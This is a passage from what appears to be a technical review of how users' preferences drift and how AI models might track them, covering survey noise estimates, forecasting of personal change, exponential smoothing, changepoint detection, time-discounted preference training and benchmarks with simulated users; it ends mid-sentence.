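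With enough repeated ratings, a researcher can also estimate noise and drift together. Treat each rating as the person's real preference plus a random error with variance σ², and suppose that real preferences wander a little between surveys, adding an amount d to the variance each time. For two ratings that are k surveys apart,

average squared difference = 2σ² + kd

If people's answers are only noisy, they will differ about as much after two weeks as after twelve, but if preferences are drifting, the difference will grow with the gap. The panel's seven surveys could be used to compare different gaps, but the 17.5 percent comes from a single two-week gap, which isn't enough to tell noise from drift.

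### How much of the 17.5 percent is noise

The retest results allow a rough estimate. If ratings of an item have a standard deviation of s across people, and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of r, the difference between them has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − r)). Take r = 0.65 from Henry and colleagues, assume that nobody's preferences really change, and treat the errors as normally distributed and independent across the six items. Then:

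| Standard deviation of ratings | Chance that one rating moves by three points or more | Chance that at least two of six do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 5% | 3% |
| 1.75 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 points | 14% | 19% |

Noise alone could therefore explain anywhere from a small part of the 17.5 percent to all of it, depending on how widely the panel's ratings are spread. The standard deviation would be 2 if people used all seven points equally often. It is probably lower for preferences that participants picked themselves, since they are likely to care about those. The value of r is also uncertain, because it comes from personality statements and might be higher or lower for ratings of spicy food.

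The panel's data provide some evidence that independent noise isn't the whole explanation. If each rating moved independently of the other five, a rate of 17.5 percent would imply an average of 2.2 moved ratings per qualifying event. The actual average was 2.61, so large moves tended to occur together. An event that affects several related preferences would produce this pattern, but so would a participant who rushed through one of the two surveys, or a few participants who use the scale erratically.

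A baseline from cancelled events would help more than any of these calculations. If, say, 12 percent of cancelled events were also followed by three-point changes in two to five ratings, the events themselves would explain only about a third of the published rate. Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of their calibration and report no rate for them. Cancelled events aren't a perfect control, since a cancelled trip can change how someone feels about travel, but they would share the same questions, people and interval.

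The 52 recurring items could provide another baseline, because participants rated them at every survey regardless of what had happened in between. One could draw random sets of six items and count how often two to five in a set moved by three points. Li and colleagues don't report this either, though they have released the data to do so. Without a baseline, the 17.5 percent is only the share of events that were followed by large moves in the ratings, and the share that caused such moves could be much smaller.

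The way participants chose the items probably also raises the rate. They picked preferences they thought the event might affect, and having said so, some may have felt they ought to report a change. An assistant that applied the rate to everything in a user's profile would overestimate how much changes.

It is also unclear how many of the changes last. Someone who has just come back from a crowded festival may rate crowds at 2 for a week and at 5 for the rest of the year. That would count as a change in the calibration, but it isn't preference drift. In later surveys, participants kept rating the preferences tied to earlier events, so the data could show how many ratings returned to their old values, but the published estimate uses only the first follow-up.

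All but one or two of the participants were under 40, nearly 99 percent had a bachelor's or master's degree, 80 percent were single, and 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training. People who rate things for a living may answer more consistently than others, or just faster. Young single people may also have less settled habits than the average user. The dataset includes only people who completed all seven surveys, which may favour people with calmer lives.

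The rate is still useful as a plausible setting for simulated users, which is what Li and colleagues needed (they chose 15 percent). For real users, it is better treated as an upper limit on how often preferences change over two weeks of ordinary planned events. A new job like Ruth's is a much larger event than most people plan in two weeks, and may well lead to more change.

### Whether people foresee their own changes

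If users could tell which of their preferences would last, an assistant could ask them how long to rely on each one. The panel data can be used to test whether they can, because at every survey but the last, participants predicted their ratings of the 52 items at each remaining survey. Economists have proposed that people overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones, which they call projection bias. If so, the predicted ratings should change less over time than the actual ratings. Li and colleagues point this out but have not published an analysis of the predictions.

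The best-known evidence on longer periods comes from *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013). Most of its more than 19,000 participants, aged 18 to 68, were recruited through a television show's website. In the study closest to everyday preferences, 7,130 people named their favourite music, food, hobby and type of vacation, and their best friend. Half of them, chosen at random, said whether each had been different ten years earlier, and the others predicted whether each would be different in ten years.

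The researchers then compared predictions and memories of the same decade of life. For example, they compared the changes 30-year-olds predicted over the next ten years with the changes 40-year-olds remembered from the past ten. At every age, people predicted fewer changes than people ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller among people over 50, and older people also reported and predicted less change overall, which is another reason to be cautious about applying rates from a young panel to everyone. Studies of personality and basic values gave similar results.

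A smaller study measured the mistake in dollars. People said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay only $80 to see a concert next week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the comparison is unfair because those looking back know how the band's later albums turned out and may have seen it many times already.

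Jarrett's main objection is that the researchers never followed anyone over time, so people's memories of how much they had changed could be wrong, rather than their predictions. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this and compared their personality results with MIDUS, a separate survey that measured the same American adults about ten years apart. On a scale where higher values mean less change, measured change was 0.52, remembered change 0.51 and predicted change 0.65. That supports their reading that the predictions were wrong, but MIDUS used a different questionnaire. Measuring people on two separate occasions also adds noise, which makes real change look larger than it was.

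The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different problem, which Berreby explained for Big Think. A person can predict no change on each item and still expect to change overall. Suppose each of the five favourites has a 40 percent chance of being different in ten years. "The same" is then the best guess for each, so a perfectly rational person would predict no changes, even though on average two of the five will change and the chance that at least one does is 92 percent. The gap between predictions and memories would then appear even if people were under no illusion.

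Quoidbach and colleagues partly answer this too. They asked 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person over the last ten years and how much they would change over the next ten, which people can answer without guessing what the changes will be. People still expected less change than others remembered. Ellenberg's explanation therefore can't fully explain that study's result, but it could still account for much of the result about favourite music and food.

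Later studies followed people over time, but they measured life satisfaction rather than preferences. MIDUS participants rated their satisfaction from 0 to 10, predicted their rating ten years ahead, and rated it again nine years later. Harris and Busseri (2019) found that most participants had not underestimated the change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson reanalyzed the same survey in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020) and found instead that participants' satisfaction had changed more than they predicted. They argued that an average can stay level while individuals' ratings rise and fall.

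Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that the disagreement is about whether to count the direction of change. Ignoring direction, they also found that satisfaction changed more than people had predicted, by an average of 0.97 points rather than 0.82. But only 36 percent of people expected too little change, while 38 percent were right to within a point and 26 percent expected too much. With direction counted, people in their thirties to fifties tended to expect too much improvement.

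Both descriptions are correct, and the average error is small, at 0.15 points on an eleven-point scale. Noise in people's answers might even explain it. Someone whose satisfaction never changed could still answer 7 one year and 8 nine years later, which would count as a change they failed to predict. They made their prediction in the same sitting as their first rating, so it is less likely to differ from that rating by chance.

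The illusion may not be universal, either. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* found it in British participants but not in Chinese ones, who expected about as much change as they remembered. People may also base their predictions on what they think is normal for their age. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and outgoing over the past ten years but expected no further increase, which roughly matches how these traits develop on average. Beliefs about what is normal can be wrong, though. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), 887 Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than nearly every other characteristic they were asked about. Data from eight long-running surveys show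 that it changes about as much as things like income and self-esteem, and often more.

A user's "always do it this way" is therefore good evidence of what they want now and weaker evidence of what they will want in several years. Ellenberg's argument is also a reason for an assistant to ask Ruth how *likely* she is to want something other than short drafts next year, which would at least let her express doubt. If it asks whether she will still want short drafts, she may say "yes" even if she thinks a change is quite possible.

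### Taste in an assistant's replies

None of the panel's 13 categories covers the tone, length or format of an assistant's replies, but HorizonBench still applies the 15 percent rate to such preferences, such as whether a simulated user wants emotional support as a story or a list of steps. People may change these preferences more often than their food preferences, because they have thought about them less. Or they may change them less often, because few events give them a reason to.

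*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Participants saw pairs of replies to the same request and said which reply they would rather receive, and whether it was slightly or much better. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. When they had called one reply only slightly better, their choice between the two was so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgments. Tastes are unlikely to change much in three days, so the inconsistency is mostly noise or preferences made up on the spot. The test was small, but it suggests that an assistant should hesitate to update a profile because a user picked one draft over another that was nearly as good.

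*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also had people judge the same pairs of replies again, after a substantial delay and with the order reversed. They rated how similar the two replies were, so the results show how consistently people perceive similarity, not how stable their preferences are.

Neither study asked the same people months apart what kind of reply they wanted, and no one seems to have directly measured yet how fast taste in style drifts. A study could do this by asking people to choose between pairs of drafts that differ only in length or tone, then showing them the same pairs again after a day, a month and a year. The share of choices that changed after a day would measure the noise, and any increase after that would be evidence of drift.

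## Theory of detection and tracking: how quickly old evidence should be discounted

An assistant has to decide how much weight to give old evidence even when nobody has measured how fast the user's preferences change. Each rating, edit or choice between two drafts is a noisy signal of what the user wants. Averaging many signals reduces the noise but makes the assistant slower to respond to change, and relying on only the last few has the opposite effect. Statisticians have worked out the best compromise for some simple cases.

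### Following a gradual drift

Suppose the length of explanation Ruth prefers is a number that moves a little between one signal and the next, as often up as down. This is a random walk. Let each step have variance q², and let each signal equal her current preference plus independent noise with variance σ². A simple tracker corrects its estimate by a fixed fraction α of the latest discrepancy:

new estimate = old estimate + α(signal − old estimate)

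This procedure, called exponential smoothing, computes a weighted average of all past signals, in which each new signal multiplies the weights of the older ones by 1 − α.

Call the long-run variance of the estimate's error V. Before the next signal arrives, Ruth's preference takes another step, so the variance of the error grows to V + q². The update keeps a share 1 − α of that error and adds a share α of the new noise. In the long run these effects balance:

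V = (1 − α)²(V + q²) + α²σ²

Solving for V gives

V = [(1 − α)²q² + α²σ²] / [α(2 − α)]

The part with q² is the error from lagging behind Ruth, and the part with σ² is the error from noise. Here are the results for σ² = 1 and q² = 0.01, where a typical step is a tenth the size of typical noise:

| α | Signals until a signal's weight halves | Error from lag | Error from noise | Total V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
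| 0.01 | 69 | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 0.095 | 7 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The middle value is best. In general, the best α solves α² + rα − r = 0, where r = q²/σ², and is close to q/σ when drift is slow. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) shows that exponential smoothing with this α coincides in the long run with the Kalman filter, the standard optimal method for this problem. So the right discount rate depends only on the ratio of drift to noise. Repeated ratings could provide estimates of both drift and noise, since d in the survey formula 2σ² + kd corresponds to q².

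An assistant should learn faster when a user is new. If it knows nothing about the user beforehand, the Kalman filter gives the first signal a weight of 1, then lowers the weight towards its long-run value as signals accumulate. This takes longer when preferences drift more slowly.

The best memory length also depends on how often the user gives signals. If preferences drift by a variance of D per week and the user gives n signals a week, then q² = D/n, and the best achievable V is roughly σ√(D/n). Four times as many signals therefore only halve the error variance. When a user gives few signals, the best memory covers fewer signals but more weeks. When signals arrive irregularly, *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* (2015) shrinks old weights according to the time elapsed, so the first signal after a long holiday counts for more.

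Real preferences probably don't follow a random walk, and the assistant's own drafts may push them in one direction. But exponential smoothing doesn't need the random-walk model to be exactly right. *A Novel Theoretical Framework for Exponential Smoothing* (2024) proves that the estimate still ends up in a neighbourhood of the true value as long as each step stays below some limit. That neighbourhood can be wide. If a preference moves steadily in one direction, the estimate at α = 0.095 lags it by nine and a half steps.

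Ruth's new job changes her preferences in one very large step. At α = 0.095 the tracker needs 23 signals to close 90 percent of the gap, which takes almost eight weeks at three signals a week. At α = 0.5 it needs only four, but its estimate stays noisy for as long as she uses the assistant. A better tracker would keep a long memory while her preferences are stable and shorten it after a change, which requires detecting the change.

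### Detecting a sudden change

The classic detector is the cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It converts each signal into y, the number of standard deviations by which the signal exceeds the user's usual level, and keeps a running sum:

new sum = max(0, old sum + y − k)

The allowance k, usually half the size of the change one wants to detect, pulls the sum back towards zero when nothing has changed. An alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a threshold h. A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects downward changes.

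*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, works through 15 artificial measurements. The usual level is 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and after the seventh measurement the level rises to 56.6. With k = ½ and h = 5, the upward sum develops like this:

| Measurement | y | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 (first after the change) | 1.95 | 1.59 |
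| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the fifth measurement after the change. Every measurement is less than 2.2 standard deviations from the usual level, so a rule that tests each one separately against a threshold of three standard deviations would miss the change.

After an alarm, the assistant has to work out which evidence is out of date. The chapter's method estimates the new level from the measurements taken since the sum was last at zero. In this run the sum had been slightly above zero since the second measurement, so the estimate includes six measurements from before the change and is too low, at 55.2. A profile rebuilt this way would keep some of Ruth's insurance e-mails.

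The chapter also gives the average number of signals before an alarm. The last column converts these into weeks for a user who gives three signals a week about the preference in question:

| Size of the change | Signals until an alarm | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No change (false alarm) | 465 | 155 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 38 | 13 |
| 1 standard deviation | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| 2 standard deviations | 4.0 | 1.3 |
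| 3 standard deviations | 2.6 | 0.9 |

Three signals a week about one preference is a lot. If the user's three signals are spread evenly over ten preferences, detecting a change of one standard deviation in any one of them takes about 35 weeks. If each of the ten got three signals a week, detection would again take three and a half weeks, but the assistant would raise a false alarm about one of them roughly every 15 weeks.

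A more sophisticated test than Cusum would not help much. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that no test with equally rare false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. The proof assumes that the signals are independent and the size of the change is known. Replies written in one bad mood aren't independent and could easily set off a false alarm, so the assistant should count them as a single signal.

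A detector can raise far fewer false alarms with little extra delay. For a change of δ standard deviations, the delay grows roughly as 2 ln(N)/δ², where N is the average number of signals between false alarms. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only about five signals to the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation change. Small changes take much longer to detect, because halving δ makes the delay about four times as long.

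Other evidence can shorten the delay in detecting a change. Factories sometimes start the sum at half the threshold after repairing a machine, in case the repair failed. According to the chapter, Lucas and Crosier found that this cuts the average delay for a one-standard-deviation change from 10.4 signals to 6.35, while the interval between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430. An assistant could also start the sum at half the threshold when a new employer appears in Ruth's e-mail signature.

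The cumulative-sum test only says whether to raise an alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead calculate a probability for every possible "run length", the number of signals since the last change. For each new signal, their method does the following:

1. For each possible run length, it calculates how probable the new signal is, given only the earlier signals in that run.
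2. It multiplies this by the current probability of that run length, then by 1 − H for the case where the run continues and by H for the case where a new run starts. H is the assumed chance of a change at any one signal.
3. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
4. It predicts the next signal by averaging the predictions from all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose Ruth has sent 20 long e-mails, all from one run, and then sends five short ones. Set H to 1 in 100, and assume that within a run each e-mail has the same unknown chance of being short, with every value equally likely at the start. The calculation gives:

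| Short e-mails so far | Probability that the old run continues | Predicted chance that the next is short | Same prediction without changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 99% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 94% | 16% | 13% |
| 3 | 73% | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 37% | 57% | 19% |
| 5 | 12% | 75% | 22% |

With H at 1 in 1,000, the old run becomes less likely than not at the sixth short e-mail instead of the fourth. So a tenfold error in the assumed rate of change matters here, but it isn't disastrous. Asking Ruth would be most useful after three or four short e-mails, when the evidence is fairly balanced and her answer would settle the matter.

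Adams and MacKay tried the method on stock returns, mining disasters and measurements from drilling a well, not on people's preferences. Kim and Kim's SPRInG and Hossain and colleagues' CAPTURE apply the idea of detecting change to personalized assistants.

### Discounting old judgments in training

A language model's weights don't store a preference as a single number that an update can adjust, so old evidence has to be discounted during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, uses pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. It normally treats old and new pairs alike. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025; first released in 2024) adapts DPO to preferences that change over time.

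They start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a reward and people usually choose the answer with the higher one. In their version the rewards depend on the time t. The probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b for a request x is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t)]))

DPO doesn't train a separate model of these rewards. Up to a constant that cancels out, it takes the reward of an answer to be τ log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀ is the probability from the original model, and τ is a scaling constant. For pair i, let Δᵢ be the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Training then minimizes

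Σ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) · log(1 + exp(−Δᵢ))

where T is the present and tᵢ is the time of the judgment. The second factor is the ordinary DPO loss, which is large when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. The first is the discount. At γ = 0.95, a judgment loses half its weight in 13 or 14 time steps, and at γ = 1 the method is ordinary DPO again.

Son and colleagues also prove a guarantee. The model's regret, meaning the expected reward it loses compared with the best model for present preferences, is at most of the order of

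d · √B · n^(−1/4)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of parameters, n the number of pairs, and B a limit on how far the true parameters move in total. The proof covers only "log-linear" models, which score answers with a weighted sum of fixed features. It also requires data from every time step, an original model that produces sufficiently varied answers, and a known value of B, from which they set γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)).

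Assuming that B is known in advance is a strong assumption. The guarantee is also weaker for a user whose preferences never stop changing. If they drift at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to n, and the bound rises as the history gets longer. The bound shrinks only if B grows more slowly than √n. Similarly, the simple tracker's error doesn't fall to zero under constant drift, however many signals it receives.

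The experiments use simulated drift. In a small artificial problem with 100 time steps, preferences stay fixed for the first third, change gradually during the second, and stay fixed again in the last. The trained model ranked more than 80 percent of new pairs correctly for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97. The formula for γ would give about 0.94. Using only the most recent pairs worked about as well with the right cutoff, but the results were more sensitive to the cutoff than to γ.

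In tests on the language model Llama 2, the researchers gradually shifted the survey answers from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting was more than 60 percent accurate, compared with around 55 percent for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that the model could in principle learn the change itself, made no meaningful difference.

Discounting old evidence had a larger advantage when preferences changed suddenly. In one experiment, an automatic judge labelled the pairs before a changepoint and a different judge labelled those after it. The researchers varied the share of pairs on which the judges disagreed. Discounting made little difference when they disagreed on up to 70 percent of pairs. When they disagreed on more and the changepoint came late, discounting was ahead by as much as 20 percentage points.

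The share of weight on the new labels explains most of this. When the change comes at step 81 of 100, only 20 percent of the pairs carry new labels, so ordinary DPO learns mainly from the old ones. With γ = 0.95, the new pairs have 65 percent of the weight. By the same calculation, they would have less than half until 14 steps after the change, so this discount would not help with a very recent change. In another experiment, where the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, the researchers computed γ from the date of the changepoint, which a deployed assistant wouldn't know without a detector. Their formula gives 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81.

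The larger obstacle to using this method for one person is the amount of data. The experiment with the two judges had 10,000 pairs, or about 100 per time step, and γ = 0.95 gives a memory of roughly 20 steps, which covers about 2,000 judgments. At three judgments a week, Ruth would need almost 13 years to provide that many. The method seems better suited to a provider that updates a shared model from many users' judgments than to one user's adapter.

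Later work has mostly changed what the model compares or when it adapts. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) handles shifts in people's standards while they score an AI system's behaviour in real time. It compares scores only within short windows and ignores differences below 5 percent of the scale. This helps when a person starts giving lower scores for the same quality. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) varies both the weights and how close the model must stay to the original from turn to turn within a conversation.

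*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) avoids retraining by inferring the current reward from a few recent choices in the model's input. In its analysis, choices alone aren't enough to identify the reward, so it also uses how long people took to decide. This is promising for an assistant with few signals because it gets more information from each one. But response time could mislead the assistant if Ruth answers slowly because a lorry has broken down.

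### Old evidence that remains useful

Researchers working on recommender systems faced the same problem much earlier. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) studied more than 100 million film ratings by Netflix customers over six years. Koren tried many rates of exponential discounting. Predictions improved as the discount became weaker and were best with no discount, even though customers' tastes and use of the rating scale changed over time.

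Koren's explanation is that many old preferences persist, and that old ratings also reveal patterns across users and films. If thousands of people liked the same two films in 2001, those films probably have something in common, even if those people's tastes have since changed. Each customer had rated only 208 films on average, so discarding old ratings removed more useful information than noise.

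Instead of discounting, he modelled the changes. In his model, a user's general tendency to give high or low ratings on day t is

long-run level + slope × dev(t) + adjustment for day t

where dev(t) grows with the time between day t and the user's average rating date. The slope captures gradual drift, and the daily adjustment captures moods. The adjustment is zero for any future day, so it can't predict anything directly. It helps because an unusually generous day no longer distorts the long-run level. An assistant could treat Ruth's furious afternoon the same way, by explaining it separately rather than averaging it into her style.

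Koren did use a form of decay in another model, which predicts a rating from the same user's ratings of related films. The influence of one rating on another fades with the time between them, at a rate learned for each user. But old and new ratings count equally when the model learns which films are related. According to the later version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, the model's typical error fell from 0.900 to 0.889 stars once it allowed for time. That was a substantial gain by the standards of the Netflix competition, where the winners took almost three years to reduce the error from 0.951 to 0.855. *Efficient Multicore Collaborative Filtering* (2011) also found a clear benefit from giving older ratings less weight when predicting a current one.

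This is consistent with the tracking formula, which deals with one preference and the signals about it. An assistant that discounts Ruth's whole archive at one rate also loses the parts that are still accurate, such as her vocabulary.

### Where a single discount rate fails

Recurring preferences are the simplest case in which discounting old evidence causes problems. If Ruth writes long, careful e-mails before an audit every 25 weeks and gives three signals a week, there are 75 signals between audits. At α = 0.095, a signal from the last audit then has less than a thousandth of its original weight, and the assistant has to relearn her audit style. *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015) argues that, in its own field, assuming recent ratings always matter more may be too simple.

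Adams and MacKay's detector has the same weakness, because it assumes that the values before and after a change are unrelated. It would detect the change at each audit but relearn the user's preference from scratch. The updating rule that Lu and colleagues use as a guide does better, because it chooses among a list of possible preferences. If "long and careful" stays on the list, a few e-mails are enough to bring it back. Koren's model can include separate terms for seasons or weekdays, though he found no significant benefit from them in the film ratings. For audits on irregular dates, the model would need some other cue.

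No value of α lets a single tracker handle context switches. Suppose Ruth wants a formality of 0 for drivers and 1 for the tax office, and a random fifth of her messages go to the tax office. A single tracker settles around 0.2, which is a little too formal for drivers and far too informal for the tax office. A larger α only makes the estimate swing towards whoever she wrote to last. Two separate trackers solve this, but the one for the tax office gets only a fifth of the signals. If both preferences drift equally fast, its error variance is about 2.2 times what it would be with all the signals. Splitting a profile into many contexts therefore makes the estimates less accurate, so it is worthwhile only where the preferences really differ.

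Traits that drift at different speeds need different rates even within one context. This table gives the error variance V for two traits with the same noise (σ² = 1), one of which takes steps ten times as large as the other:

| α | Slow trait (q² = 0.0001) | Fast trait (q² = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 0.017 | 0.17 |
| 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.095 |

The best rate for either trait makes the error variance for the other about five times its minimum. A compromise rate of 0.03 makes both variances about 1.7 to 1.8 times their minimums. *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts* (2018) instead models the components of a preference separately when making recommendations, since they drift to different degrees.

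Separate rates for each trait are hard to estimate, because a few signals a week are hardly enough to learn how fast one trait drifts for one user, let alone dozens. A provider could estimate a typical rate for each trait from many users, start everyone at those rates, and adjust a person's rates only as their own evidence accumulates.

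## Tests with simulated users: do assistants notice that a preference has changed?

To test whether an assistant keeps up with a user's changing preferences, researchers have to know what the user wanted at each point and when that changed. Real conversations don't record either. As Li and colleagues point out, one history can fit several different sequences of preferences, so nobody can establish which reply was right. With simulated users, a program first sets what the user wants and when it changes, and a language model then writes months of conversation to match. The researchers therefore know which replies are right, though a real person's preferences might not have changed in the same way.

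### A question from HorizonBench

HorizonBench has 360 simulated users, one of whom is a restaurant owner named Mei Ling Chen. In late September, she tells her assistant about a breakup. She likes the images in its replies, asks for more stories like that, and tells it to keep the same mood next time. The program that generates her history then records that she likes emotional support in the form of a story.

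Over the next two months, life events such as a fire at her restaurant and a national heritage award change several of her preferences. In November, the entry for emotional support switches from stories to a step-by-step action plan. For each event, the generator adds a short conversation in which she mentions what happened but not what she now wants.

On 4 December she is nervous about a radio debate the next day and asks for "a confidence jolt". The model under test receives her whole history, about 370,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and five possible replies. The correct reply gives three steps for the debate. Another, which fits her old preference, tells a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall at dawn. The other three offer questions to reflect on, quick tips, and sympathy.

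Li and colleagues generated 45,006 questions like this and gave each one to five models without the full history. They kept only the 4,245 that all five got wrong, so that a model could not answer correctly just by picking the reply that sounds best. In 59 percent of these questions, the preference had changed since the user first expressed it.

### How often models choose the old value

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing, which is possible because the filter removes questions where the right answer looks attractive on its own. When a preference had changed, the models chose the old value in 29.2 percent of their errors, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Accuracy was also 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than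 on unchanged ones, and it was lower for all 25 models.

These effects are consistent but small. On questions about changed preferences, the models were wrong about 75 percent of the time and chose the old value about 22 percent of the time. If their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options, they would have chosen it about 19 percent of the time. Average accuracy on unchanged preferences was only 27.9 percent, so most of HorizonBench's difficulty does not come from preference changes.

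The excess of old values also depends on which language model wrote the questions:

| Model that wrote the questions | Questions | Old value as a share of errors | Accuracy on changed minus unchanged preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | 38.2% | −2.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 25.7% | −2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 24.6% | −2.5 points |

Nearly all of the excess comes from the questions that o3 wrote, which make up less than a quarter of the total. One possible reason for the excess is that 25 percent is the wrong baseline. A language model wrote the other wrong replies to contrast as much as possible with the right one, whereas the generator once produced the old value as a natural fit for this user. The reply based on the old value may therefore be the most plausible wrong one, especially when o3 writes it. A better baseline would be how often the same models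 choose the old value without seeing the history.

The filter makes it even harder to tell how large the effect is. With a looser filter, which kept questions that at least three of the five models got wrong, average accuracy was 38.9 percent and the old value made up 54.3 percent of errors. This means the models chose the old value in about a third of all their answers on changed preferences. The accuracy gap hardly changed, at 2.5 points, which makes it the steadier of the two measures, but it compares different questions and could partly reflect differences in difficulty.

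### Adding one sentence

A smaller experiment avoids both problems by keeping the questions fixed and changing only the history. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues removed everything except the conversations that expressed the old value, the one about the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new value. This cut the typical history from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. In another version, they also added a sentence in which the user says that her preference changed after the event and what it is now. They tested two of the newest models:

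| History | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: old value | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: old value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Stating the preference change raised accuracy by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Argon. This is the best evidence in HorizonBench that models fail to update when a user's preference changes.

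The result is much stronger for GPT-6 Astra than for Gemini 4 Argon. As a control, the researchers replaced the added sentence with one about clearing out an e-mail inbox. Compared with having no added sentence, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy stayed the same, but Gemini 4 Argon's rose by 4.6 points. That rise may be due to chance, but if it isn't, only about 6 points of Gemini 4 Argon's improvement come from learning about the change.

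GPT-6 Astra also got half of the questions wrong when the history stated the answer outright. Unclear replies may be part of the problem. When the two models read single replies and had to identify which of the five values each expressed, they chose the intended value only 82 percent of the time.

### Does an event imply one new preference?

A fire or an award doesn't obviously make a person prefer lists to stories. If reasonable people would draw different conclusions from the same event, a model that misses the designated conclusion has made only a minor error.

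Li and colleagues checked this with 60 questions. Three annotators saw the user's profile, the old value and what the user wrote about the event, and chose which of the five values now described her. A majority chose the intended value in 86.7 percent of cases, and all three did in 70 percent. With only 60 questions, the true majority rate could be from about 76 to 93 percent. The annotators had an easier task than the models because they knew which preference to think about and which event mattered.

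Ambiguity explains some of the errors but not most of them. On the 42 questions where all three annotators chose the intended value, the 25 models averaged 29.9 percent, hardly better than on the full set. With the full history, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2 percent on these questions and GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3 percent. Gemini 4 Argon's remaining errors may come as much from unclear questions as from a failure to update. If the annotators' 86.7 percent and the 82 percent for recognizing a reply's value are independent, only about 71 percent of questions have both a predictable new value and a recognizable right answer.

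It is harder to say whether an assistant should draw such conclusions about a real user at all. Since few events in the human panel changed people's preferences, an assistant that knows only that something has happened should usually keep the old preference. The events in HorizonBench are probably better evidence of a changed preference than the average event, because a language model wrote them to explain a change it had to produce. But Ruth's move to the haulage firm didn't have to make her e-mails shorter, since someone else in that job might have kept writing long ones or started telephoning.

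### Finding the evidence and using it

Memory programs and search tools, which are meant to save a model from reading the whole history, mostly made results worse in HorizonBench. Li and colleagues replaced the history with ten turns, picked by keyword, by similarity of meaning (in two versions) or by date. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 percent to between 40 and 43 percent. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 percent of the questions, while a random draw of the same size would have found it for 22.1 percent. The conversation and the question can have little in common, as when the first is about a restaurant fire and the second asks for a confidence jolt.

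With Mem0, a program that has a language model write memories as conversations arrive, accuracy was 19.9 percent, about the same as the 19.3 percent with the full history. We can't conclude much about Mem0 from this, because GPT-4.1, the model answering the questions, scored no better than guessing even with the full history. A more informative test used two stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. They first took notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any changed preference and the reason for it, and then answered from the notes. Astra's accuracy was 27.0 percent when it read the conversations themselves and 21.5 percent when it used notes, while Argon's fell from 58.0 to 42.0 percent. If the model doesn't recognize a change while taking notes, the notes will preserve the old preference and may omit the clue that it has ended.

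Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, look more closely at the step between finding evidence and acting on it. Their 400 scenarios each contain an old statement and a later one that undermines it without mentioning it. In one example, a user says that he enjoys cycling to work every day, and months later that he has broken his leg playing basketball. The researchers bury the two conversations among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in all, and then test the model in three ways. These are the average scores over both kinds of conflict in the benchmark:

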